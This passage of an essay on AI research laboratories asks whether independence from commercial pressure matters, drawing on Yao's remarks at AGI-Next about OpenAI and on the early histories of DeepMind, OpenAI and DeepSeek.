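When the moderator at AGI-Next asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm, Yao named OpenAI, although he thought commercial pressure had weakened its ability to innovate. OpenAI's mathematical results later that year support his choice. A laboratory can evidently continue to produce original work after giving up much of its independence, if it keeps its money, chips and researchers.

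Independence probably matters most at the beginning, when few outsiders believe in a laboratory's aim. A company with quarterly targets is unlikely to have funded Hassabis's team through the months when its program kept losing at Pong, and venture capitalists turned Liang down in 2023. The early DeepMind and OpenAI are therefore the right standard for judging whether China can start such a laboratory, while their later history is a better guide to the pressures DeepSeek will face as it grows.
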